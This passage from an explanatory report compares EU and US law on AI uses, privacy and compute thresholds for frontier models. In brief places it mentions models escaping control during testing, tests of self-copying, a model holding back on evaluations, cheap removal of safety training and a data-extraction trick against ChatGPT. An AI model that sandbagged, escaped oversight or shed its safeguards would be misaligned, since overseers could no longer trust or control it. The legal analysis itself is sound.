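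This kind of enforcement also depends on who runs the agency. In 2024 the FTC stopped the company Rytr from selling an AI service that could write fake customer reviews. Under Trump, the commission cancelled that order in December 2025.

In the United States, employers who use hiring software must obey the same discrimination laws as other employers. These laws can forbid a neutral-looking test that puts one group at an unjustified disadvantage, which is how most biased software would harm applicants. In April 2025 Trump told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but applicants can still sue.

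States have added their own rules. Texas bans AI developed with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, but Bowen and Lölfing note that an unequal effect alone does not prove a violation. Minnesota banned "nudification" technology from August 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the ban as a restriction on free speech, and a federal judge refused to block it, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue (AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). xAI has appealed.

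### Colorado's law

Colorado's 2024 law was the closest American equivalent to the EU's high-risk rules. Developers and users of high-risk systems would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The law would also have required annual impact assessments, risk management programmes and reports of discrimination to the state's attorney general, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

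Colorado's AI bias law was due to take effect in February 2026. StateScoop reported that legislators postponed it to June after technology companies complained about its cost and its effect on innovation. In April 2026, xAI sued, arguing that the law was unconstitutional, and the US Justice Department joined the case on the company's side. This was the Trump administration's first court action to limit state AI regulation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, joined the other parties in asking for a pause because the legislature might change the law. A judge agreed, and on 14 May the governor signed a replacement, so the original law never took effect.

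The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers software that materially influences decisions about jobs, education, housing, loans, insurance, health care or public services. If the Lyon company sold its tool in Colorado, it would have to tell employers about the tool's intended uses, training data and known limits. An employer would have to tell applicants that it used the tool and, within 30 days of rejecting someone, explain the tool's role in the decision.

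The applicant could then correct factual errors and ask for a human review, as far as this was commercially reasonable. The reviewer would have to consider the original evidence and could not simply defer to the software. The new law has no general duty to prevent discrimination and does not require annual impact assessments. It mainly helps people after a decision has gone against them, while the EU's rules are meant to uncover bias before the tool is on sale.

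Employers and consumer groups still disagree about how the law should work. Weiser's draft rules of October 2026 presume that software influenced a decision if a person looked at its output and then reached the same result. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected for the US Chamber of Commerce that a reviewer might have agreed with the software for independent reasons. That is true, but it seems fair to make the employer prove it, because the employer can present evidence of an independent review and the applicant has no way of knowing what the recruiter was thinking. In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, the privacy advocacy group EPIC complains, by contrast, that the law exempts too many industries.

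As of early December 2026, Colorado's new law was due to take effect on 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that xAI's lawsuit could delay it. Weiser has said he will focus first on "egregious and intentional violations". California's rules on automated decisions under its privacy law start on the same day (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026).

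### Do these rules help with long-term safety?

Rules on uses offer some protection against catastrophic harm. The EU's high-risk list includes safety components in critical infrastructure, so an AI system that helps protect a power grid will need testing, logs and a person who can override it. Those precautions would help if the system failed by accident, came under attack or began to act against its operator's wishes. Regulators will also gain experience inspecting AI systems, which they will need for harder cases.

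Most of these duties depend on the purpose a company declares, which is their main weakness. Colorado exempts a general chatbot if nobody markets or intends it for important decisions about people and its terms of use forbid that use. In the EU, a company can likewise state that others must not turn its system into a high-risk one. If another company does so anyway, that company takes over the provider's duties, and the original provider does not have to help it comply.

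This is sensible for hiring, because the company that turns a chatbot into a recruitment tool knows much more than the chatbot's maker about how employers will use it. But, as with Newsom's objection to SB 1047, the reasoning does not apply to catastrophic risks. A model that could help with a biological weapon might be released to the public as a writing assistant, subject only to a requirement that people be told they are talking to a machine. A model could also escape its developer's control during testing, before it has any customers or declared use.

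The EU's new ban on sexual imagery partly avoids this weakness. A provider can break it without intending to make such images, if its system can easily produce them and has poor safeguards. Lawmakers could write a similar rule about help with weapons, but it would be harder to enforce. Investigators can test an image generator in an afternoon, while testing whether a model gives real help with a weapon requires rare expertise and may itself be dangerous. The ban also lets developers build the underlying ability, so under a similar rule for weapons, a thief could still steal a capable model and remove its safeguards. The EU therefore needed separate duties that apply to general-purpose models whatever purpose the provider intends.

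The AI Act also excludes AI systems that governments or companies use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. A company that sells targeting software only to armies has no duties under the Act for that software, but if it also sells a version to the police, the Act can apply to that version.

This is a serious gap for long-term safety, because a loss of control could be especially dangerous in a weapons system. In the United States, Colorado's law does not cover weapons, since it deals with decisions about consumers. The Pentagon's own policy, Directive 3000.09, requires commanders and operators to be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the Pentagon can change it without a vote in Congress.

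## Privacy law and AI

Privacy law covers information about people. Unlike rules on particular uses, it can therefore apply while a developer is still collecting training data, before anyone has decided what the model will do. European regulators used it against chatbots before the AI Act became law. In March 2023, an order from the Italian data protection authority led OpenAI to block ChatGPT in Italy.

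### Two starting points

In the EU, data protection is a fundamental right. Article 8 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which has the same legal force as the EU's treaties, requires anyone who uses personal data to do so fairly, for a specified purpose, and with the person's consent or another basis in law. The GDPR turns this into detailed duties. A company needs a legal basis to use personal data, even if the data are public and nobody is harmed.

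Unlike EU law, American law mostly lets a company use personal data unless a particular law forbids it. The US Constitution does not mention privacy, and the privacy protections courts have found in it restrain the government, not companies. Congress has passed separate laws for health care, banking, credit reports and children under 13. The health privacy law, for example, covers a medical record in a hospital's files but usually not a copy the patient pastes into a chatbot. The FTC fills part of the gap by treating a broken privacy promise as a deceptive business practice.

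Supporters of a federal privacy law counted 22 states with privacy laws of their own in June 2026, according to IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026), a news agency report. These state laws generally exempt information that is lawfully public. A developer that copies public web pages about a Californian therefore has few duties under California's privacy law, but public information about a Parisian is still personal data under the GDPR. This is probably the most important difference for AI, because language models are trained largely on public text.

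### The GDPR and language models

The GDPR recognises six legal bases for using personal data. Consent is the best known, but a developer can't ask everyone whose name appears somewhere in billions of web pages. Developers usually rely on "legitimate interests" instead. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, explained how this works for AI in December 2024. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) sets out a three-step test:

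1. The developer must have an interest that is lawful, clearly described and real. Building a conversational assistant can qualify.
2. It must need the data for that purpose, with no less intrusive way of achieving it. Regulators should look closely at how much personal data the developer uses.
3. The interests and rights of the people in the data must not outweigh the developer's interest.

The third step depends heavily on what people could reasonably expect. Regulators may consider where the data came from, whether the person has any relationship with the developer, and whether the person knows the information is online. A developer can strengthen its case with extra safeguards, such as not collecting data from certain websites, but measures the GDPR already requires do not count.

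A large company can pass the GDPR's legitimate interest test. In June 2024, Meta postponed its plan to train AI on the public posts of adult European users after the Irish regulator intervened. It went ahead in May 2025 with clearer notices and a form for objecting. A German consumer group asked a court in Cologne to stop the training, but the court refused in a preliminary ruling, finding that Meta could rely on its legitimate interest.

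The GDPR gives extra protection to sensitive data, such as information about health, religion, political views and sexuality. A developer who relies on a legitimate interest to use such data also needs a specific exception, such as the person's explicit consent or their having clearly made the information public. Neither of these exceptions covers a blog post about a neighbour's cancer. No developer can find and remove every such sentence, so almost every large language model would be in breach under a strict reading of the law.

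#### Access and erasure

People can ask a company for a copy of their data and, in many situations, have it corrected or erased. This is fairly simple with a customer database, but a language model consists of billions of numbers, and no particular group of them holds one person's data. The developer can delete a document from the training data and block the chatbot from producing a name, but removing what the model has already learned may require retraining it. Techniques for making a model "unlearn" something are still unreliable.

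In March 2025, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint on behalf of a Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen. ChatGPT had produced an answer that falsely named him as the murderer of two of his sons and included correct details such as his home town. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, and noyb argued that blocking such an answer only hides the error.

People can also object to a company's use of their data, but ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* calls this right "largely theoretical" once a model has been trained on the data, because there is no obvious way to extract one person's contribution. That is a good reason to let people object before training starts, as Meta did, though people who have never used a company's services are unlikely to hear about its plans.

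#### Automated decisions and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to face a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. A company can make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law allows them, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the company must let the person ask for human intervention and contest the result. A company might hope to avoid these rules by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends.

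The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but it explained only the general method because it considered the details a trade secret. It also argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise only the lender would owe her an explanation, which it could not give.

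The ruling could apply to the hiring tool from Lyon. If employers almost always follow its ranking, the software company might itself be responsible for an automated decision, at least where it controls how the tool uses applicants' data. Article 22 already applies, while the AI Act's high-risk duties do not yet. But the court did not say how much reliance is enough, and an applicant would struggle to prove how closely recruiters follow the ranking.

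In February 2025, the court said that a person in such a case can require the company to describe, in terms they can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to their data. The company does not have to hand over a complicated formula, and doing so would not be enough.

### When is a model anonymous?

The EDPB wrote its opinion because the Irish regulator asked whether a model trained on personal data is itself personal data. If it is, every company that runs the model needs a legal basis for doing so. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to it, but still covers people's conversations with the model. Hamburg's regulator had argued in July 2024 that language models do not store personal data.

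The EDPB rejected such a general answer and said regulators should judge each model separately. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model or obtain such data through questions, deliberately or by accident. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. They should base their judgment on the developer's records of how it limited personal data in training and how well the model resists attacks.

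Many language models would probably fail this test. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities got ChatGPT to reproduce a real person's contact details from its training data by asking it to repeat one word forever. OpenAI could block that trick, but a developer has to show that other methods won't work either.

The Irish regulator also asked what happens to a model after unlawful training. The EDPB considered three situations:

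| Situation after unlawful training | Effect on later use of the model |
|---|---|
| The model contains personal data and the same company runs it | Regulators decide case by case whether the later use is also unlawful |
| The model contains personal data and another company runs it | Regulators consider whether that company properly checked how the developer had trained the model |
| The developer makes the model anonymous before anyone uses it | The earlier breach should not affect use of the model |

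If the Lyon company builds its tool on someone else's model, it should therefore check where the training data came from and whether a regulator or court has found a breach. The riskier its use of the model, the more thorough these checks should be. A small company may struggle to do this well because developers reveal little about their training data.

The third situation favours developers, because a company could collect data unlawfully, train a model on it, anonymise the model and keep selling it. Regulators can still punish the original collection, but the fine may be much less than the model is worth.

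### The Italian ChatGPT case

On 20 March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later, the Italian regulator, the Garante, issued an emergency order that temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT there.

On 11 April the Garante set out conditions for ChatGPT's return. OpenAI had to:

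- explain publicly how it used personal data to train its models;
- let people object to this use, including people who had never used ChatGPT;
- let people ask it to correct false information about them, or erase the information if it could not correct it;
- rely on consent or legitimate interests for training, not on its contract with users;
- ask users for their age, and later introduce a proper system of age verification;
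- run an information campaign in the Italian media.

OpenAI made enough changes to bring ChatGPT back on 28 April, about four weeks after blocking it. The Garante continued its investigation, opened formal proceedings in January 2024 and announced a 15 million euro fine that December. According to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*, the Garante found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and had not been open enough with users. It also found that the company had not reported the March 2023 breach to the regulator, verified users' ages or run the information campaign as ordered.

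The Garante ordered a new six-month campaign on radio, television and the internet and in newspapers. OpenAI said the fine was nearly twenty times its revenue in Italy during the relevant period. The regulator said it had already taken the company's "cooperative stance" into account, ThePrint reported.

OpenAI challenged the decision in court. In March 2025, a judge in Rome suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a financial guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026, the court annulled the whole decision, ruling only on which country's regulator was responsible (Tribunale di Roma (2026)).

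Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with its main European office in one member state deals mainly with that state's regulator, even when its data processing affects people elsewhere in the EU. OpenAI had no European office when it launched ChatGPT. It set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, and the Irish regulator recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's European base on 15 February 2024, less than three weeks after Italy's regulator, the Garante, opened formal proceedings.

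The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date, and it had sent the continuing ones to Ireland. The judge disagreed. A 2019 EDPB opinion says that an unfinished case moves to the new lead regulator, and the judge found no legal basis for an exception for completed violations. Such an exception would also force a court to examine the violations before it knew whether the regulator had the power to act. The Garante should have handed over the whole case in February 2024.

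The judge did not consider OpenAI's other arguments, so no court has decided whether the company trained ChatGPT lawfully. An early commentary, the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), incorrectly states that the ruling overturned the substance of the Garante's decision.

PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) describes the case as evidence of a structural weakness in European enforcement. OpenAI founded its Irish subsidiary six days before the Italian ban, so it cannot have been responding to the ban. But the ruling creates a bad incentive, because a company can launch a service in Europe without an office there and, if a regulator starts a case, open an office in another country and have the case transferred. The Garante also fined the maker of the companion chatbot Replika 5 million euros in 2025, so OpenAI's was not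 the only GDPR fine for a chatbot, although the article calls it the only fine ever imposed on a generative AI launch.

### The proposal to ease the GDPR for AI

In November 2025, the Commission proposed to change the GDPR through the Digital Omnibus, a separate bill from the AI Omnibus. The proposal would confirm that companies may rely on legitimate interests to train and run AI, subject to conditions, and would create an exception for sensitive data that end up in AI training by accident. It would also narrow the definition of personal data. According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, data with the names replaced by codes would not be personal data for a company that received them and had no means of identifying anyone.

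The Commission described its amendments as technical changes that would preserve the same protection of fundamental rights. National governments were sceptical at first. An early Council draft dropped the new definition and the changes to Article 22, and the digital rights network EDRi welcomed both deletions in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). In April 2026 the governments also turned against the clause on AI training, and Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported the matter as settled.

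The Council of the EU adopted its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as announced in its *Digital rulebook* (2026), and restored the AI clause. The Council still wants to keep the existing definition of personal data. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, it also wants safeguards for the use of sensitive data in AI training. Negotiations on the final text cannot start until the Parliament agrees its own position, which it had not done when the Council acted. The existing GDPR rules remain in force until the two institutions agree.

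Supporters of the AI clause mainly want legal certainty. The European AI Forum's *Digital Omnibus on Data* (2026) criticizes unclear law, differences in national enforcement and high compliance costs, and argues that the United States and China have made large-scale training easier. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) supports both the AI clause and the exception for sensitive data. The exception is easier to defend, since the current rule requires developers to do something close to impossible.

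The main criticism of the Council's text came from noyb, whose founder, Max Schrems, has twice persuaded the Court of Justice to strike down a data agreement between the EU and the United States. noyb's *AI* (2026) calls the clause "digital expropriation" and argues that the law would automatically presume that a company's interest in AI outweighs people's rights, even for old chats and for people who were never its customers. The Council referred to the right to object and to companies' general duty to comply, but noyb points out that both would apply anyway.

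How much the clause would change the law depends on this presumption. Companies can already rely on legitimate interests, as the Cologne case showed, and ZTFR thought that the Commission's version clarified the law without transforming it. But if noyb is right about the Council's version, the third step of the test would lose most of its force, because the person whose data is used would always start at a disadvantage.

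The two sides also disagree about who would benefit. The European AI Forum speaks for start-ups that find compliance expensive, while noyb argues that the gains would go mostly to American companies that have collected personal data for decades. Both could be right, because clearer rules would save a small company a lot in legal fees but would be worth more to Google or Meta, which have far more data to use. An exception limited to personal data collected by accident would help the start-ups without giving large platforms so much freedom to use people's old messages.

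### American privacy law

#### Orders to delete models

In several cases, the FTC has made companies delete AI models that they built with wrongly obtained data. This remedy is harsher than anything European regulators have done to OpenAI.

Everalbum, a photo storage company, used its customers' pictures to help train facial recognition software. The FTC accused it of misleading customers about when it used facial recognition and of keeping the photos of people who had closed their accounts. In 2021 the company agreed to delete the photos and the models it had trained on them. The next year, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, settled a case about a weight-loss app that had collected data from children under 13 without their parents' permission. It paid $1.5 million and had to destroy the algorithms it had developed with the data. Rite Aid's 2023 settlement included a similar requirement.

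Deleting a model stops a company from keeping what it gained by breaking the law. The FTC did not have to show that anyone could extract a customer's photo from Everalbum's models. Under the EDPB's third situation, by contrast, an anonymous model can stay in use even if it was trained on unlawfully processed data.

However, these models were fairly small, and the companies accepted the orders in settlements. The FTC also needs a specific violation, such as a broken promise, and copying public web pages may not be one. A court might consider it disproportionate to destroy a frontier model because a tiny part of its training data was unlawful. If the developer had published the model's weights, a deletion order would also not remove the copies other people had made.

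#### California and Illinois

California's privacy law comes closest to the GDPR, and the state has a separate agency to enforce it. The agency's rules on automated decisions apply from 1 January 2027 to decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education and health care. Companies must tell people before they use automated technology to make these decisions, explain afterwards how it worked if someone asks, and in many cases let people opt out. They can often avoid offering an opt-out by letting people appeal to a human who can change the decision.

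The rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human judgment. They don't apply to an employer if a recruiter understands the software's output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to decide differently. Earlier drafts also covered tools that played an important part in a decision, but the agency narrowed the rules after businesses objected. The final rules are weaker than the SCHUFA ruling in one respect, because they apply to the company that makes the decision but not to a separate firm that only supplies a score.

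Another California law, in force since January 2025, states that personal information can exist inside an AI system that can produce it. This is close to the EDPB's view of language models. The exemption for public information still limits what Californians can demand, because much of the information a model holds about them came from public pages.

Illinois has a narrower law with stronger enforcement. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to get written consent before they collect fingerprints, voiceprints or face scans. People can sue a company that violates their rights under the act, without proving further harm, for $1,000 if the company was negligent or $5,000 if it acted intentionally or recklessly. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case about its tool for recognising people in photos.

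In 2023, the state's highest court ruled that every scan could count as a separate violation. The fast-food chain White Castle, which scanned its employees' fingerprints, estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion. Lawmakers amended the law the next year so that a person can normally recover damages only once.

A lawsuit under Illinois law restrained Clearview AI more than European fines did, because an American court could enforce the settlement. The company copied billions of faces from the internet for a search engine that it sells mainly to police. In 2022 it settled the Illinois case by agreeing not to sell its database to most private companies anywhere in the United States. European regulators have fined Clearview tens of millions of euros, including 30.5 million in the Netherlands, but it has no European office and denies that the GDPR applies to it.

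#### The search for a federal law

In April 2024 the Democratic senator and Republican representative who led the congressional committees responsible for privacy published a draft of the American Privacy Rights Act. It would have limited companies to the personal data they needed, replaced most state privacy laws and let people sue over many violations. Civil rights groups withdrew their support in June, after a new version dropped the protections against discriminatory algorithms. House Republican leaders also opposed the bill, and the House committee cancelled a vote on it minutes before it was due to start.

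A similar bill had failed in 2022. AdExchanger's *Does the new federal data privacy bill have a snowball’s chance* attributes both failures to the same two disputes, over whether federal law should displace state law and whether people should have a right to sue. Republicans and business groups generally want federal law to displace state law, and Democrats generally want a right to sue, so both bills offered each side something.

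The newest bill, the SECURE Data Act, which House Republicans introduced on 21 April 2026, mostly abandons that bargain. According to IAPP's *SECURE Data Act analysis of the new federal privacy bill*, it would displace any state law that "relates to" its subject, leave enforcement to the FTC and state attorneys general, and give individuals no right to sue. In *Springtime in Washington means it's time for another round*, Kerry (2026) expected the draft to deepen the existing divisions.

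The think tank ITIF considers the bill a vast improvement on its predecessors, and its *Comparing Recent Federal Data Privacy Bills* (2026) points out that states run by both parties have adopted similar rules. Fitzgerald (2026), of the advocacy group EPIC, told Congress that their adoption shows the influence of large technology companies, and that the bill is weaker than the weakest state law. California's privacy agency objected that the bill would take protections away from more than 100 million Americans and does not require risk assessments (Security Boulevard's *Hey Rocky Watch Me Pull a Rabbit Out of My Hat* (2026)). The bill displaces state law so broadly that it would probably override California's rules on automated decisions too.

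The bill was still in committee at the end of August 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB8413* (2026). It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers and have little reason to revive it in this form.

Narrower bills may have a better chance of passing than a general privacy law. In June, the House passed a children's online safety bill after negotiators agreed on its privacy provisions, but the Senate had a competing measure (Roll Call, *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage*, 2026). On 3 December, a Democratic representative introduced a bill on how the federal government handles personal data (April McClain Delaney, *Representative April McClain Delaney Introduces Bill to Strengthen Privacy Protections*, 2026). As of early December 2026, the United States had no general federal privacy law.

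### Does privacy law help with long-term safety?

Privacy law has been most useful so far because it lets regulators act quickly. The Garante acted against ChatGPT ten days after the data breach, without waiting for a new law or a trial. In January 2025 it ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, within days of its chatbot becoming popular. After the Rome judgment, the GDPR still lets any national regulator take urgent measures for up to three months, even when another country's regulator is in charge of the case.

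The GDPR also applies during training, so a privacy regulator could in principle order a developer to stop using personal data in the middle of a training run.

But a regulator can use these powers only to protect people's data and related rights. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its most capable model, about two weeks before the Italian ban. The company's safety report on the model described outside tests of whether it could copy itself and acquire resources. None of the Garante's conditions for ChatGPT's return dealt with such abilities, and a privacy regulator had no particular expertise in judging them. A model trained only on virus genomes might contain no personal data, in which case the GDPR would not apply to it, however dangerous it was.

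The Italian order also applied only to people in Italy, and OpenAI kept running the same model everywhere else. Such an order is a reasonable way to protect Italians' data, but it would not protect Italy from an epidemic that someone in another country started with a model's help.

The GDPR's security rules may help a little to keep model weights secure. Companies must protect personal data against theft and normally report a breach within 72 hours if it puts people at risk. If a model contains personal data under the EDPB's test, these duties should cover its weights, which a criminal or a foreign government might want to steal for reasons unrelated to that data. A developer that made its model anonymous would lose this legal reason to guard it.

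Privacy and safety can also conflict. Someone planning a biological attack might spread their questions over several weeks and several accounts, so that each one looks like ordinary coursework. To notice the pattern, a developer has to keep conversations and connect them to one person. But many people tell chatbots things they would not tell a friend, and the GDPR requires companies to delete or anonymize personal data once they no longer need it.

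The law does not forbid such monitoring. The EDPB lists improving threat detection in an information system as an example of a legitimate interest, and preventing a mass killing is surely a stronger one. The developer must still show that it needs the data and that no less intrusive method would work. One compromise is to delete ordinary conversations quickly and keep suspicious ones for longer. Anthropic's policy in 2025, for example, allowed it to keep conversations for up to two years if its safety software had flagged them. This works well against a person who asks one alarming question, but less well against an attacker who spreads questions over time, because the early ones may be deleted before anyone has a reason to connect them to later ones.

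Some business customers go further and pay for a service in which the developer stores none of their conversations. A hospital, for example, has good reasons to want this. But the developer then has to catch misuse as it happens, because it will have no record to examine later.

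## Which models are covered, and from what stage

Most AI models could not cause a catastrophe, so laws on catastrophic risk need a way to pick out the few that might. The EU and the American states rely mainly on training compute, though California's threshold is ten times the EU's. The federal government's June 2026 order relies on a secret test of hacking ability.

The laws also differ on whether a developer has duties before releasing a model. The question became urgent in July 2026, when models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing got into other organisations' computer systems.

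### The EU's thresholds

The AI Act defines a general-purpose model by what it can do, without a numerical threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add one. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images or video. A consultation draft had suggested 10^22 FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), so the final version excludes some smaller models.

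The number is only a guide. A program that transcribes speech might exceed it and still do a single job, while a smaller model can count if it is versatile enough.

The stricter rules apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk. The main legal test, in Article 51 of the Act (reproduced on ai-act-law.eu), is whether a model has "high impact capabilities". *Recital 111*, one of the Act's explanatory paragraphs (reproduced by Mishcon de Reya), defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Regulators cannot easily measure this, so the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities. The total includes computing used for fine-tuning (further training after the main run) and for producing artificial training data.

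A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. In the notification, the provider can argue that the model is less capable than the best ones, or poses no systemic risk for some other reason. If the Commission agrees, the stricter duties end when it informs the provider. If the Commission disagrees, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold, so a provider that ignores them while waiting for the decision is taking a risk.

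This argument should get easier to win for models near the threshold, because the threshold stays fixed until the Commission changes it, while the most advanced models keep improving. A model that was among the best in 2023 may now be far behind.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Mishcon de Reya lists the criteria, which include benchmark results, the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and the number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. This is weak evidence of danger, since a model that summarises invoices well could reach 10,000 businesses. The autonomy and benchmark criteria are much more useful for long-term safety.

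A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation. If the Commission keeps it, the provider can ask again after six months, according to Hannes Snellman, a law firm that publishes an annotated copy of the Act. The Commission must also publish a list of the models with systemic risk.

#### Open-weight models

A developer that publishes a model's weights lets anyone download, run and change it. The AI Act exempts some of these developers from keeping technical documentation for the authorities, preparing documents for companies that build on the model, and appointing a representative in the EU. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

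The exemption applies only if the licence allows anyone to use, change and share the model, and the developer does not charge for it. The exemption never applies to a model with systemic risk.

That limit makes sense, because a developer that discovers a danger a month after release cannot recall the weights. Testing before release therefore matters more for an open model than for a closed one. Under SB 53, a developer in California has the same duties whether its model is open or closed.

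#### Modified models

Companies often train an existing model further for their own purposes. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that significantly changes someone else's model in this way becomes the provider of a new model. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that what counts as significant depends on the case, but the Commission will generally presume a significant change if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used for the original.

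If the company doesn't know how much that was, it can use a third of 10^23 FLOP, or a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk.

The new provider of an ordinary general-purpose model has to document only its own changes. If the model has systemic risk, the provider must meet all the safety duties and notify the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

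Few companies that modify a model will ever use a third of its original training compute, the threshold for becoming its provider under the Commission's guidelines. The Commission wanted that result, because it would be absurd to treat every firm that adapts a chatbot to its own documents as an AI developer. But the threshold also misses the removal of safety training, which is the modification that matters most for safety. In 2023, Pranav Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from one of Meta's open-weight models, Llama 2-Chat 13B, for less than $200. Nobody who does the same to a more dangerous model will become its provider under the guidelines. The burden therefore stays with the original developer, which has to assume before release that someone will remove the safeguards.

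### The tests in the state laws

SB 53 covers frontier models, which it defines as foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material changes the developer makes later. A small firm that adapts another company's frontier model does not become a frontier developer, because a frontier developer must itself use, or plan to use, that much computing.

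The law then divides developers by revenue. As Bowen and Lölfing note, the heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to "large frontier developers", whose annual revenue, including that of affiliated companies, is above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers still have to tell the state about critical safety incidents and publish a report when they release a frontier model.

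New York's RAISE Act ended up close to this. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million, much like SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul's amendments replaced the spending test with a revenue test, again set at $500 million a year. Illinois SB 315 follows the same pattern and requires annual audits only of large frontier developers.

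The revenue test protects university laboratories and start-ups from paperwork they can't afford, but a company's income is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without a product on sale. If such a company trained a model above California's threshold, it would have only the lighter duties. The spending test in the first version of New York's bill would have suited it better, because a developer without revenue still has to pay for computing.

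### A worked example

Developers can estimate training compute with a simple formula:

**compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it trains on, often short words or parts of words. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more operations per parameter.

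Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This is 3.6 times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but about a third of California's. The developer would have to notify the Commission, but SB 53 would not apply to the model.

The example is close to a real model, Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024. Meta trained it on slightly more than 15 trillion tokens and reported using 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

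If the developer then used another 7 × 10^25 FLOP on reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.06 × 10^26 and the model would become a frontier model under California law. If another company modified the original model, the EU would presume that company to be a provider once the modification used about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, a third of the original compute.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Estimated FLOP | EU | California |
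|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model | 1 billion | 17 trillion | 1.0 × 10^23 | General-purpose | Not covered |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion active | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | General-purpose | Not covered |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | General-purpose | Not covered |
| The example | 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Presumed systemic risk | Not covered |
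| A larger model | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Presumed systemic risk | Frontier model |

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. The formula counts only the active parameters, so a very large model of this kind can stay below the thresholds.

### Is compute a good measure?

Compute is useful mainly because a developer can estimate it before training, when the model's abilities can't yet be tested. A small company can also quickly tell that the rules don't apply to it. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, so the thresholds cover most of the models that regulators should worry about.

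A model may also do worse on a test than it could, because its developer used the wrong instructions or because the model held back. A low test score doesn't hide how much computing went into the model, but the developer could hide it. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarised an open letter from several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The signatories pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute.

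The biggest problem with a compute threshold is that developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less compute. Anson Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 10^25 in a little over two years. A fixed threshold would then exclude models as capable as those it was meant to cover.

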